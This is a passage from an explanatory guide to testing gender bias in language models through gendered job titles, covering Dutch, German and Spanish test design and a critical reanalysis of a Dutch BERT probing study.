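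The evidence best supports the view that a masculine title in French or German makes men easier to think of, even in jobs without a male stereotype, but doesn't rule women out. The difference between favouring men and excluding women matters to anyone labelling a model's answers, because each predicts different behaviour when the text goes on to mention a woman.

Greek offers a closer parallel to Dutch words like *directeur*. Many Greek titles are common-gender nouns with a typically masculine ending. Chalyvidou and Weber showed people such a title and then a pronoun, and asked whether the pronoun was masculine or feminine. People were slower to identify "he" after "beautician" than after "plumber", as the stereotype predicts. The job made no significant difference to how quickly they identified "she". Chalyvidou and Weber argue that the masculine ending had already weakened the association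 between beauticians and women.

There is less evidence for Dutch. Misersky and colleagues mention studies of German- and Dutch-speaking schoolchildren, who were more likely to think they couldn't succeed in a job when its title was masculine. *The interpretation of masculine personal nouns in German and Dutch* (De Backer and De Cuypere, 2012) compares the two languages in an experiment and is the nearest human precedent for a test of Dutch titles. The German results shouldn't be assumed to hold for Dutch, because a singular masculine title constrains the words around it more in German than in Dutch.

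### What to ask of a model

Human readers use explicit statements of gender, but may take longer to read those that contradict their expectations. The Spanish readers in the 1996 study were no longer surprised by the time they reached the pronoun. *Brain potentials reflect violations of gender stereotypes* (Osterhout, Bersick and McLaughlin, 1997) found a similar pattern in English readers. A pronoun that conflicted with a job's stereotype, such as *herself* for a doctor, produced a P600-like brain wave even when readers judged the sentence acceptable.

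A language model can fairly be held to the same standard. After *De vrouw is een* ("The woman is a"), the model may give *loodgieter* ("plumber") a lower probability than it would after *De man is een*, much as a person might hesitate. If it then refers to the plumber as *hij* ("he"), it has lost information that human readers keep. A test should therefore score the drop in probability and the final interpretation separately. It also needs jobs without a stereotype, because German readers had some trouble with women after a masculine title even when the job was neutral. The size of the drop has no human benchmark, because human hesitation is measured in microvolts or milliseconds, which can't be converted into a model's probabilities.

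When the text doesn't give a person's gender, matching human readers' assumptions is a poor goal for a model. A model that assumes a *directeur* is a man may be doing what many readers do, but it will be wrong whenever the director is a woman.

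## Choosing job titles and building the crossed sentences

A Dutch test can keep *De vrouw is een …* ("The woman is a …") and change only the title, from *directeur* to *directrice*. Any difference in the model's response then comes from the title, but not necessarily from its gendered ending. The two words may also differ in how often they appear in the training data, in prestige, or in the job they name. Much of the work of designing such a test is finding pairs without these other differences and deciding which jobs to classify as stereotypically female or male.

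### Pairs that differ only in the ending

The unmarked title in each pair has to be one that speakers use for women, or the sentence itself will be odd. De Caluwe and van Santen's question, whether "Ellen de Vries is X" is acceptable, is a quick check. By their 2001 judgement, *kapper* ("hairdresser", feminine *kapster*) passes but *verpleger* ("nurse") fails. Klein and colleagues included *verpleger* in the 46 pairs of Dutch titles they published for their test.

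Both words must also name the same job. *Schilder* can mean a house painter or an artist, but *schilderes* usually means an artist. The list gives 6.7% women for this pair, which almost certainly refers to house painters. The official Dutch classification groups *schilders* with paperhangers, according to *Beroepenindeling ROA-CBS 2014 (BRC 2014) Editie 2025* (2026), a guide by the Maastricht research centre ROA and the national statistics office, CBS. Swapping *schilder* for *schilderes* therefore changes the job as well as the ending, and the percentage applies to only one of the two jobs. *Bestuurder*, also on the list, can mean a board member or a driver.

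Feminine titles are usually rarer than unmarked ones. *Psycholoog* was five times as common as *psychologe* in de Caluwe and van Santen's corpus, and other pairs differ more. *Metaalbewerkster* ("female metalworker") may not occur in the 26 million words of Dutch books that Klein and colleagues used. Models split rare words into pieces, so this one might become *metaal*, *bewerk* and *ster*, and the model would have to rely on what it had learned about *-ster* from other words. A researcher should count both forms in the model's training text, or in similar text if the developer hasn't released it, then drop pairs in which one form hardly occurs and include the frequency ratio of the remaining pairs in the analysis. The researcher should also check the spelling. The published list misspells *vrachtwagenchauffeuse* ("female lorry driver") as *vrachtwagenchauffeusse*. If the test sentences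 had the same error, the model was tested on a word that doesn't exist.

Connotation is harder to measure. One method is to show speakers a sentence about a woman, using *directeur* for half of them and *directrice* for the other half, and ask how senior or competent she sounds. If the answers differ, the pair differs in more than gender marking. *Docent* and *docente* ("lecturer") seem less likely to differ in connotation than *directeur* and *directrice*, but raters should judge both pairs. The raters should come from the region whose Dutch makes up most of the model's training data, since Flemish speakers find many feminine titles more natural than speakers in the Netherlands do.

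### Where the stereotype label comes from

Labour statistics are the usual source, because they are free and cover most jobs, but they describe groups of occupations, while the test uses single titles. The current Dutch classification has 115 groups. ROA and CBS aim for at least 15,000 workers in each so that survey figures are reliable, and they merge groups that would be smaller, for example managers in farming and fishing with managers in industry. They also put chefs with cooks, because the two work in the same sector and usually have the same training. In the list of 46 pairs, 19 titles have the same percentage as at least one other title. Psychologists and sociologists are both listed as 79.6% women, presumably because they share a group. Researchers can run custom analyses with the 436 finer occupations in the underlying survey.

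Ratings measure what people believe. Misersky, Gygax and colleagues (2013), in *Norms on the gender perception of role nouns*, asked 1,408 speakers of seven languages, all students, to estimate the share of women in up to 422 roles, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Speakers of German and other languages with gendered titles saw both the masculine and the feminine form, because the masculine alone might have led them to think of more men. The results were similar across languages, with a correlation of 0.92 between the German and English averages (1 would be perfect agreement).

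The wording of the questionnaires still mattered. French raters estimated that 43% of cleaners were women, while averages in the other six languages ran from 71% to 87%. The French questionnaire called cleaners *techniciens de surface* ("surface technicians"), an official-sounding term that may have brought different people to mind. Zunino and colleagues avoided this problem in Spanish and Italian by leaving out the job title and asking, for example, whether more women or more men serve customers in butcher's shops.

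*True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms* (Garnham, Doehren and Gygax, 2015) tested how well beliefs match the statistics by comparing the English ratings with British figures, mostly official, for 290 roles. The correlation was 0.76. It rose to 0.85 without the roles whose figures Garnham and colleagues considered questionable, and for those roles alone it was only 0.27. Most were questionable because the official category fitted the title badly. "Manager", for instance, appeared in 1,336 official job descriptions. Statistics are therefore a reasonable substitute for ratings across a long list of jobs, but they can be badly wrong about a particular title. They are also unreliable for small occupations. The British figures show no female shoemakers because there were too few to estimate, but Garnham and colleagues calculated that women's true share could be as high as 43%.

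Corpus counts are easy to misread, even though they come from the kind of text a language model learns from. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, counted phrases such as "female carpenter" and "male nurse" for 37 English occupations. The title refers to the idea that people mention what is unusual, such as the colour of a blue banana, which would make "female" most common before the titles of jobs that few women do. On Reddit, however, writers put "female" before a job title more often when more women did the job (a correlation of 0.50), and the same was true of "male" and men (0.42). A researcher who took "female X" as a sign that women are rare in a job would get many labels backwards.

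Counting how often a Dutch title refers to men or women causes a different error. In de Caluwe and van Santen's corpus, psychology would count as a male job because writers called most of the women *psychologe*, although women now hold about four in five psychology jobs in the Dutch figures. The count is useful as a separate variable because it measures the writing habits that a test should distinguish from the stereotype.

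A stereotype is an expectation, so ratings from people in the country being studied are the best label, with labour statistics as a fallback. The seven-language study covers German but neither Dutch nor Spanish, although its online questionnaire has a Spanish version. A later extension, *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns*, adds Chinese, Finnish and Russian. A researcher working on Dutch would have to collect new ratings, because borrowing them from a neighbouring country is risky. Zunino and colleagues classed a job as female if at least 51% of answers were that more women than men did it. Only 4 of the 35 jobs qualified in Italy, where people more often answered that the numbers were equal, so the team had to replace the female group with a "not male" one.

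### Why artists become a male job

Klein and colleagues labelled a job female if more than half its workers were women, and male otherwise. This puts *kunstenaar* ("artist"), at 41.0% women, in the same group as *metaalbewerker* ("metalworker"), at 3.2%. Yet few people seem to think of artists as mostly men, since the average estimates of the share of women among artists ranged from 45% to 53% across the seven languages.

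| Job | Women in Dutch statistics | German raters' estimate | Label with a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| architect | 35.7% | 42% | male |
| biologist | 38.0% | 52% | male |
| artist | 41.0% | 50% | male |
| cleaner | 75.2% | 75% | female |
| bookkeeper | 75.3% | 48% | female |
| hairdresser | 90.2% | 78% | female |

The two columns of percentages come from different countries and dates, and most of the German raters were female students, so a gap between the columns doesn't prove that either is wrong. For bookkeepers, Czech and Slovak raters gave 72% and 71%, much closer to the Dutch figure than the German rating was. Still, the table shows that the labels for biologists and bookkeepers depend on which source is used.

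Poor labels usually hide a stereotype rather than create one. If a model treats artists neutrally but the analysis counts them as a male job, the measured difference between male and female jobs shrinks. Stricter limits on which jobs count as male or female help. BEC-Pro used such limits and also had a balanced group, but the Dutch list has no balanced jobs, since none fall between artist at 41.0% and librarian at 62.5%. Balanced jobs are useful because a job stereotype can't explain a male reading of them. If a model still places the woman in *De vrouw is een …* on the male side, the cause may be the way writers use unmarked titles or a general tendency to assume men.

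A continuous measure avoids the cut-off altogether. The simplest is the share of women minus 50%, so that a balanced job scores zero, an artist −9 and a metalworker −46.8. Ju and colleagues also define a job's "genderedness", which ignores the direction of the imbalance. If *p* is the share of women, it is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Genderedness is 0 for a job split evenly between women and men, and 1 for a job that only women or only men do. In the Dutch figures, it is 0.02 for artists, 0.44 for nurses and 0.80 for metalworkers. Genderedness is useful for choosing balanced jobs, but the analysis needs the signed share to distinguish jobs done mostly by women, such as nursing, from jobs done mostly by men, such as metalworking.

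### Crossing person, ending and job

The test now independently varies the subject cue, the marking of the title and the stereotype label of the job. Each has two values, so there are eight combinations, called cells.

| Subject and title | Male-majority job | Female-majority job |
|---|---|---|
| man, unmarked | *De man is een directeur* | *De man is een kapper* |
| woman, unmarked | *De vrouw is een directeur* | *De vrouw is een kapper* |
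| woman, feminine-marked | *De vrouw is een directrice* | *De vrouw is een kapster* |
| man, feminine-marked | missing | missing |

Two cells stay empty because Dutch speakers don't call a man a *directrice*, a *kapster* or a *verpleegster*. Klein and colleagues excluded such sentences as ungrammatical. In the other six cells, comparing the first two rows shows the effect of the subject cue, comparing the second and third shows the effect of the ending, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the job.

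Each cell needs many sentences, with several subject words and many titles. The subject words should come in pairs such as *de oom* and *de tante* ("the uncle", "the aunt") and suit an adult with a job. Klein and colleagues' female subjects include *het meisje* ("the little girl"), who is probably too young to be a director, and *het wijf*, a derogatory word for a woman. Dutch speakers more often leave out the article *een* ("a") before a job title and say *De vrouw is directeur*, so a test should include that version in case the model assigns *een* a low probability there.

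Klein and colleagues describe their third factor as whether the sentence is pro-stereotypical or anti-stereotypical. That depends on both the subject and the job, since *kapper* is pro-stereotypical after *de vrouw* and anti-stereotypical after *de man*. Using the job's own stereotype label instead keeps the factors separate and makes the next step easier.

### A model for the six cells

Suppose the researcher records whether the language model's representation or answer falls on the female side. The probability of this can be written as an equation:

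logit P(female) = b0 + b1·woman + b2·suffix + b3·job + b4·suffix×job + b5·woman×job

*Woman* is 1 if the subject is a woman and 0 if the subject is a man. *Suffix* is 1 for a feminine-marked title, and *job* is 1 for a female-majority job. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 0, 88% becomes about 2 and 12% about −2. Using log-odds keeps the equation's predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

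With invented values of −2.0, 2.5, 1.5, 1.0, −0.5 and 0.5 for b0 to b5, the cells come out like this:

| Sentence | Coefficients that apply | Log-odds | Female-coded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *De man is een directeur* | b0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| *De vrouw is een directeur* | b0 + b1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| *De vrouw is een directrice* | b0 + b1 + b2 | 2.0 | 88% |
| *De man is een kapper* | b0 + b3 | −1.0 | 27% |
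| *De vrouw is een kapper* | b0 + b1 + b3 + b5 | 2.0 | 88% |
| *De vrouw is een kapster* | all six | 3.0 | 95% |

In words, the coefficients mean the following:

- **b0** is the starting point, a man with an unmarked title in a male-majority job.
- **b1** is the effect of replacing the man with a woman while the title stays unmarked and the job male-majority. Here the female-coded share rises from 12% to 62%. A b1 near zero would mean that the model hardly uses the subject cue.
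- **b2** is what the ending adds when the subject is already a woman and the job is male-majority, here a rise from 62% to 88%.
- **b3** is the effect of the job when the subject is a man. The rise from 12% to 27% means that the model mistakes male hairdressers for women more often than male directors.
- **b4** is how much more, or less, the ending adds in female-majority jobs.
- **b5** is how much more, or less, the subject cue matters in female-majority jobs.

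A model that always followed the subject would have a large b1 and a small b2, while one that relied on the ending instead would have a b1 near zero and a large b2. Stereotypes appear mainly in b3, but b3 can also include differences in how writers use *directeur* and *kapper*, so the analysis should also include the corpus counts.

The interactions b4 and b5 need careful interpretation because the relative sizes of effects can differ between log-odds and percentages. The ending adds 26 percentage points for directors and only 7 for hairdressers, but the hairdresser sentence was already at 88% without it. In log-odds, the two effects are much closer, at 1.5 and 1.0.

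The equation has no subject×suffix term to measure whether the ending works differently for men and women, because every sentence with the ending has a woman as its subject. The *woman×suffix* and *suffix* columns are therefore identical, and no statistical method can separate their effects. As a result, b2 describes the ending's effect only when the subject is female. Sentences with a neutral subject partly address this limitation. Comparing *Ik ben directeur* with *Ik ben directrice* ("I am a director") shows what the ending does when no other word gives the person's gender, but not what it would do with *de man* as the subject.

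With six coefficients for six cells, the equation always fits the six percentages perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that it is right. The equation is useful because it separates the effects, allows a continuous label in place of *job*, and helps to estimate uncertainty properly.

### Why a thousand sentences may count as eighty

*De tante is een directeur* and *De moeder is een directeur* aren't independent tests of how a model treats male jobs, because both use the job title *directeur*. If something about that word makes the model treat it as male, the results for both sentences will lean that way. Twenty sentences with *directeur* would still test only one job title.

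When comparing jobs, sentences that share a title are not independent evidence. Suppose 40 titles each appear with 25 subject words, making 1,000 sentences, and results for the same title have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard formula, those sentences carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.5), or 77, independent ones. Adding subject words hardly increases that number, so a more precise comparison requires more titles. Klein and colleagues tested their differences with a method that treats every sentence as independent, so their p-values are probably too small. Their largest differences would likely remain significant in an analysis that accounts for shared titles, but one with a p-value of 0.04 might not.

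A mixed model deals with the problem by giving each title its own deviation from the average. The more the titles within a group vary, the greater the uncertainty around b3. Subject words and sentence patterns can have their own deviations too. Zunino and colleagues used this method for their human judgements, with a deviation for each participant and each job. The analysis should also let b2 differ between titles and estimate its average, because the ending in *kapster* may help a model more than the one in *metaalbewerkster*.

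If every sentence with a feminine-marked title falls on the female side, the log-odds are infinite and the software can't give a sensible estimate. The researcher can then analyse how far each word lies along the gender direction instead of only which side it is on. All these sentences also test a single language model. Training it again from different random starting numbers could change the results, so researchers need to test several models before drawing conclusions about Dutch models in general.

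### German and Spanish versions

German and Spanish can fill the same cells, but not with equally natural sentences.

| | German | Spanish, two feminine options | Spanish, one form |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, unmarked | *Der Mann ist Ingenieur* | *el juez* | *el dentista* |
| woman, unmarked | *Die Frau ist Ingenieur* | *la juez* | *la dentista* |
| woman, feminine-marked | *Die Frau ist Ingenieurin* | *la jueza* | none |

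The second row is the weak point in German. Speakers today normally say *Die Frau ist Ingenieurin* ("The woman is an engineer"). *Die Frau ist Ingenieur* is understandable, and women in East Germany often described themselves this way, but many readers now find it dated or odd. A model that has trouble with it may be reacting to unusual German. This problem doesn't arise with *De vrouw is directeur*, which is everyday Dutch. Researchers should therefore have German speakers rate the sentences first and compare the model's difficulty with those ratings. They should also leave out the article, as German speakers normally do, because switching from *ein Ingenieur* to *eine Ingenieurin* changes two words at once.

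Ratings for German are already available from Misersky and colleagues' seven-language study, whose raters estimated that women make up 26% of engineers, 50% of artists and 78% of hairdressers. These three jobs can serve as the male-stereotyped, balanced and female-stereotyped cases. For hairdressers, the test should use *Friseurin* because the older *Friseuse* can sound belittling.

In Spanish the article can serve as the subject cue. *La juez* and *la jueza* ("the judge") both refer to a woman and are standard, though preferences vary by country and speaker. Together with *el juez* they give the same three cells as *directeur* and *directrice*. *Dentista* has only one form, so b2 and b4 disappear from the equation and the test measures only whether the model follows *el* or *la*. The rest of the sentence must not reveal the gender. *La juez llegó tarde* ("The judge arrived late") is suitable,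 but *La juez está cansada* ("The judge is tired") isn't, because the adjective also shows that the judge is a woman.

Most Spanish titles don't allow this. *La abogado* is not standard for a female lawyer, so *el abogado* and *la abogada* change article and ending together, as BEC-Pro's German pairs did. Titles that work like *juez* include *presidente*, *concejal* ("councillor"), *fiscal* ("prosecutor") and *médico* ("doctor"). Many are prestigious and historically male, which leaves few candidates for the female-majority column. *Asistente* is unsuitable because its two feminine forms differ in meaning. *La asistente* is an assistant, but in Spain *la asistenta* is usually a domestic cleaner. A Spanish test may therefore have to use titles like *juez* to study the ending and titles like *dentista* to compare jobs.

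### Design faults and their symptoms

Many of these faults leave a recognisable trace in the results.

| Fault | What the results look like |
|---|---|
| Person and ending always change together | Male and female jobs get nearly the same scores |
| Labels come from another country, or translation changed the job | The job effect is weak, and some titles fall on the "wrong" side |
| A 50% cut-off separates male from female jobs | The job effect grows when jobs near 50% drop out |
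| Feminine titles are much rarer than unmarked ones | The ending's effect depends on how common the word is |
| A pair names two different jobs | One title lies far from the others in its group |
| A cue word has two meanings, such as *zij* ("she" or "they") | One subject word behaves unlike the rest |
| The average for women mixes marked and unmarked titles | The model seems to recognise women better than it does without the ending |
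| Accuracy is the only measure | A model that always answers "male" gets every man right |
| The analysis treats sentences as independent | P-values are tiny, but removing a few titles changes the result |

Poor documentation makes the second fault hard for outsiders to detect. Gamboa and colleagues examined 124 bias tests for languages other than English. For 65 of them, the developers involved local annotators or experts but kept no record of the cultural problems they had dealt with, and for another 14 they ignored culture. Developers of a job-title test can avoid this by publishing the full list of pairs with the source of each label, as Klein and colleagues did. Without that list, outsiders could not have noticed that *schilderes* has the percentage for house painters.

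## A worked example from a Dutch BERT model

Klein and colleagues tested a Dutch BERT model on all six usable cells of the crossed design and concluded that it often ignores an explicit statement that the person is a woman. Their figures show that the measured gender hardly depends on the subject of the sentence when the title is unmarked, but it is less clear whether the model ignored the subject or the measurement failed to detect its effect.

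### The model

They trained the model from scratch so that they knew exactly what text it had learned from and could examine the model at many points during training. They used the books section of SoNaR-500, a large collection of written Dutch. This section contains 508 books with about 26 million words. They trained on 80% of the text, kept the rest for checks, and did not correct the imbalance between women and men in the books.

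The model trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training text. At the end, its average loss on text outside the training set was 2.23. The loss for a hidden word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so 2.23 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%. That is far better than guessing from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces, so the model had clearly learned a good deal of Dutch.

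### How the classifier finds a gender direction

To find the gender direction, Klein and colleagues started from word pairs such as *vader* and *moeder* ("father", "mother") or *koning* and *koningin* ("king", "queen"). The paper mentions 60 pairs, but the published list has 31 pairs (62 words). They left out *zij* ("she" or "they") and *haar* ("her" or "hair") because of their double meanings. For each word, they took up to 200 occurrences from the books and recorded the 768 numbers in the model's last layer. This gave 5,170 male examples and 4,798 female ones.

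They then trained a linear support vector machine to tell the two groups apart. If each word had only two numbers, the examples would be points on a sheet of paper, and the method would draw a straight line between the groups, with as wide a gap on either side as possible and some allowance for points on the wrong side. With 768 numbers, the line becomes a flat surface. The classifier consists of a list of 768 weights, *w*, and one extra number, *b*. For a word with representation *x*, it calculates

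*w*·*x* + *b*

where *w*·*x* means multiplying each number in *x* by its weight and adding up the results. A positive total means male and a negative one female. The weights also define the gender direction, which runs at right angles to the surface, from the female side to the male side.

For the job titles, Klein and colleagues used a simpler formula:

score = *w*·*x*

Again, a positive score counts as male and a negative one as female. With only two dimensions and invented weights of 2 and −1, a title at (0.3, 0.8) would score 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and count as female. But if *b* were 0.5, the full classifier would give the same title a score of 0.3 and classify it as male. The paper doesn't report *b*, so readers can't tell how often omitting it changes the classification. The omission moves the border in the same direction for all titles. This could make the model seem to lean towards men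 or women in general, but it couldn't by itself create a difference between *De man is een directeur* and *De vrouw is een directeur*.

### Gender during training

Klein and colleagues trained a new classifier at each saved stage of the model. They tested it on words left out of its training data, although a classifier tested on *moeder* may have been trained on *grootmoeder* ("grandmother") and *schoonmoeder* ("mother-in-law"). Accuracy began near 50%, passed 68% by the end of the second epoch and levelled off above 92% after about epoch 20.

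The method comes from *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022), which followed gender through the training of an English LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. The LSTM reached about 93% after three epochs. Klein and colleagues describe gender as developing more gradually in the Dutch model, but the two models' epochs differ in length, which makes them hard to compare. Three epochs of the English text come to about 270 million words, and 20 epochs of the Dutch text to about 420 million. An LSTM also learns from predicting every word, whereas a masked model predicts only a selection, 15% of positions in the original *BERT* paper (2018). The Dutch model may simply have had less to learn from in each epoch.

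The two models differ more clearly in where they store gender. In the English model, just one of the numbers representing each word was enough to classify gender with about 90% accuracy. The best single number in the Dutch model, number 211, reached about 77%. Removing it made almost no difference, and accuracy with the remaining 767 numbers was still above 92%.

Klein and colleagues also found that male information was spread over many dimensions and female information concentrated in a few. They trained a classifier on each dimension separately and measured recall, the proportion of each gender's examples it recognised. Male recall was high in many dimensions, while female recall was below 10% in several groups of dimensions and reached 74% in the best group. They take this as a sign that male is the model's default.

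The slightly larger number of male examples may explain part of the pattern. If a dimension holds no information about gender, a classifier makes the fewest errors by labeling everything male, which gives 100% recall for male examples and zero for female ones. Using equal numbers of examples, or weighting the two classes equally, would show how much of the asymmetry remains. Van der Wal and colleagues used a different method and found a related asymmetry in English, where the dominant number mainly separated female words from the rest, while the other numbers mainly separated male words.

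### From accuracy to female-coded share

The test sentences all have the form "[person] is een [job title]". Klein and colleagues combined their subject words with 46 pairs of titles and report 5,148 sentences, which is not a multiple of 46, as it would be if every subject were combined with every listed title. For each sentence, they computed the title's score and counted the sentence as correct if the score's sign matched the subject's gender. Overall, 82.5% of the pro-stereotypical sentences and 43.7% of the anti-stereotypical ones were correct.

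The classifier placed 93% of unmarked titles for male-majority jobs on the male side when the subject was a man, and 91% when the subject was a woman. Accuracy is an awkward measure here because the 93% looks like successful use of *De man*, even though changing the subject made little difference. The female-coded share makes this visible because it records where the titles fall, regardless of the right answer. It equals the accuracy for female subjects and 100% minus the accuracy for male subjects, since errors for male subjects are titles placed on the female side.

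| Title | Subject | Job | Accuracy | Female-coded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unmarked | woman | female-majority | 60% | 60% |
| unmarked | man | female-majority | 40% | 60% |
| unmarked | woman | male-majority | 9% | 9% |
| unmarked | man | male-majority | 93% | 7% |
| feminine-marked | woman | female-majority | 97% | 97% |
| feminine-marked | woman | male-majority | 83% | 83% |

The last column was calculated for this reference. Klein and colleagues report only the accuracies, rounded to whole percentages in these cells, so any difference between two shares could be off by about a point.

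Subtracting the shares gives the size of each effect. The right-hand column repeats the comparison in log-odds, the scale of the six-cell equation.

| Comparison | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| woman instead of man, female-majority job | 0 | 0.0 |
| woman instead of man, male-majority job | 2 | 0.3 |
| female- instead of male-majority job, woman, unmarked title | 51 | 2.7 |
| female- instead of male-majority job, man, unmarked title | 53 | 3.0 |
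| female- instead of male-majority job, woman, marked title | 14 | 1.9 |
| adding the ending, female-majority job | 37 | 3.1 |
| adding the ending, male-majority job | 74 | 3.9 |

Replacing the man with a woman changes almost nothing. The job has a large effect when its title isn't marked for gender, and the title's ending has an even larger effect.

The ending raises the share by 74 points in male-majority jobs and by 37 in female-majority jobs, but most of that gap arises because the share in female-majority jobs started at 60% and could rise by at most 40 points. In log-odds the two effects are closer, at 3.9 and 3.1. The stereotype effect likewise appears to shrink from about 50 points to 14 once the title has an ending, but in log-odds it falls only from 2.7 to 1.9. With the ending, most titles come out as female, but words like *directrice* are still less likely to than words like *kapster*.

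### Three claims to revise

According to Klein and colleagues, anti-stereotypical sentences reduce the model's accuracy more when the subject is a man. Accuracy falls by 53 points for men, from 93% to 40%, but by only 32 points for women, from 78% to 46%. However, the figures for women average results for marked and unmarked titles, while all the titles for men are unmarked. With unmarked titles alone, accuracy for women falls by 51 points, from 60% to 9%, which is nearly the same as the drop for men.

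The paper's abstract also states that unmarked titles systematically default to a male interpretation. That is true of the male-majority jobs, but in female-majority jobs, 60% of the sentences with unmarked titles fall on the female side, even with a man as the subject. The results fit a strong stereotype effect plus a general lean towards men better. On average, women hold 75% of the jobs in one group and 25% in the other, so stereotypes alone should push the titles about equally far in opposite directions. Instead, 60% of the sentences fall on the female side in the first group and about 8% in the second. The lean could come from writers who use unmarked titles mostly for men, or from the missing *b*.

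Klein and colleagues write that titles with a feminine ending fall on the female side regardless of the pronoun. They did not test such titles with a male subject, so the data support this only for women.

### Did the model ignore the subject?

The paper's most striking result is that the subject has almost no effect. Klein and colleagues interpret this as a failure to integrate context, in which the model has learned that plumbers are men and *De vrouw* ("the woman") doesn't override that association, but their method doesn't rule out other explanations.

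Counting only which side of the border a title falls on can hide changes in its score. If *loodgieter* ("plumber") scored 3.0 after *De man* and 1.0 after *De vrouw*, the change of subject would have moved it most of the way to the border, but both sentences would count as male and the measured effect would be zero. Klein and colleagues already have the numbers to reveal such a shift by averaging the difference in score between matching sentences. Still, if the subject moved titles substantially, more of those near the border would probably cross it, particularly in the female-majority group, where the titles divide 60 to 40.

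The subject's gender may also lie along a different direction from the one the classifier learned. The classifier learned from words like *moeder*, whose meaning includes gender, whereas *loodgieter* can only get the subject's gender from the rest of the sentence. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) found signs that a model can represent these two kinds of gender separately. They studied ELMo, an English model slightly older than BERT, and compared its representations of job titles in sentences that differed only in words such as *he* and *she*. The differences lay mainly along two directions. In the examples they plotted, one direction separated sentences about men from sentences about women, and the other separated titles such as *lawyer* from titles such as *nurse*.

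Zhao and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the person's gender from the representation of the job title alone. It was right for 95.1% of the men and 80.6% of the women. ELMo's representation of the job title therefore contained information about the stated gender, less reliably for women but well above chance. A direction learned from *vader* and *moeder* might have missed much of this information.

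The same check would work for the Dutch model. A researcher could train a classifier to predict the subject's gender from the model's representations of unmarked job titles, then test it on unseen titles. Accuracy near 50% would support Klein and colleagues' interpretation. High accuracy would mean that the model had encoded the information from *De vrouw*, but outside the original direction. That direction probably captures some context, since the occurrences of *moeder* came from real sentences, many of which presumably contained other words for women.

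The choice of layer could matter just as much. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) measured how much information each layer of a masked model retains about the word at a given position. The amount fell as the representation took in the surrounding words, then rose in the top two layers. It rose because masked training uses the last layer to predict the word, so the word's identity matters more there than its context.

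Klein and colleagues left the job title visible and examined only the last layer. If their model works the same way, *directeur* would look much the same there whoever the subject is, and *directrice* would look very different from *directeur*, which are the study's two main results. Middle layers might show more influence from the subject. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several models, including BERT, on 32 tasks such as sorting texts by topic, and found that some middle layer nearly always did better than the last one. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reports that gender bias enters English BERT in the fifth layer. Klein and colleagues recommend a layer-by-layer analysis as a next step, which needs no new model or sentences.

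Even if the information turned up in another layer or direction, a job title's position along the original direction could still affect what the model does. Van der Wal and colleagues tested this in their English LSTM. They measured whether the model treated a sentence about, say, a janitor playing the guitar as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. A job's position along the gender direction predicted this fairly well, with a correlation of 0.6 at the end of training. When they removed the gender direction from the model's word representations, the bias in the similarity task fell, so the direction was part of the cause. The Dutch study has no such test, so it shows where job titles lie but not whether the model would call the woman *hij* ("he").

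### A small model

A well-trained model might also simply do better. The Dutch training text is tiny by the standards of such models.

| Model | Text |
|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues' Dutch BERT | 26 million words, including the parts kept for checks |
| *BERTje*, Dutch | 2.4 billion tokens |
| original English BERT | 3.3 billion words |
| *RobBERT*, Dutch | 6.6 billion words |
| *ChocoLlama*, Dutch text for a text-generating model | 32 billion tokens |

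Tokens are words or pieces of words, so the units differ somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap. The *BERTje* (2019) model has the same 12-layer design as Klein and colleagues' model but was trained on roughly 90 times as much text. The *RobBERT* (2020) model was trained on about 250 times as much text as Klein and colleagues' model. *ChocoLlama* (2024) describes the largest of these Dutch collections, which its developers used to train an existing English-centred model on Dutch.

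Job titles are rare in a small corpus. In van der Wal and colleagues' 90 million words of English Wikipedia, *nurse* occurs 783 times and *receptionist* 66 times. At the same rate, *receptionist* would occur about 19 times in 26 million words, though the rate in novels may be higher or lower. A model can't learn much from so few examples about how a title behaves after *De vrouw*, and many titles probably never occur there. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that the female association appeared earlier in training for *nurse* than for *receptionist*, which they attribute to *nurse* being more frequent and more closely linked with words for women.

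Klein and colleagues needed their own model to follow training from the start, but their final test uses only the finished model. Running the same sentences through the much larger Dutch models would show whether the subject effect stays near zero. Until someone does this, the evidence is limited to one small model trained once, and applying the result to BERT models in general, let alone chatbots, would be a guess.

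### Endings among the words that define the direction

Four of the female words used to define the gender direction have feminine endings: *koningin*, *prinses* ("princess"), *barones* ("baroness") and *hertogin* ("duchess"). This makes the test somewhat circular. If the classifier learned that *-in* and *-es* are female, it would place *kokkin* ("female cook") on the female side for its ending alone, and endings would then appear to be a strong cue.

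The overlap is probably too small to explain the result. The four words supply 445 of the 4,798 female examples, or 9%. Among the 46 feminine job titles, only *kokkin*, *onderwijzeres* ("teacher"), *kunstenares* ("artist"), *schilderes* ("painter") and perhaps *bibliothecaresse* ("librarian") share an ending with any of the four. Half the titles end in *-ster* and another 13 in *-e*, endings that none of the four words have. Retraining the classifier without these pairs would be easy and would remove the doubt.

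### Significance tests and a single sentence pattern

The significance tests by Klein and colleagues do not account for each title recurring with about 26 subject words. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for such grouping tripled the estimated uncertainty of scores on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

A deliberately harsh check counts each title only once, as if it gave the same result in all its sentences. The comparisons then rest on 27 female-majority and 19 male-majority titles. A z-value is a difference divided by its uncertainty, and statisticians often call a difference significant if its z-value is beyond about 2 in either direction. Under this check, the effect of the job with unmarked titles still has a z-value of about 3.5 when the subject is a woman, and the two effects of the ending have values of about 3.3 and 4.6. The z-value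 for the 14-point effect of the job with marked titles drops to about 1.7. The large effects are therefore still significant, but the stereotype effect that seems to remain with marked titles could come from a few titles.

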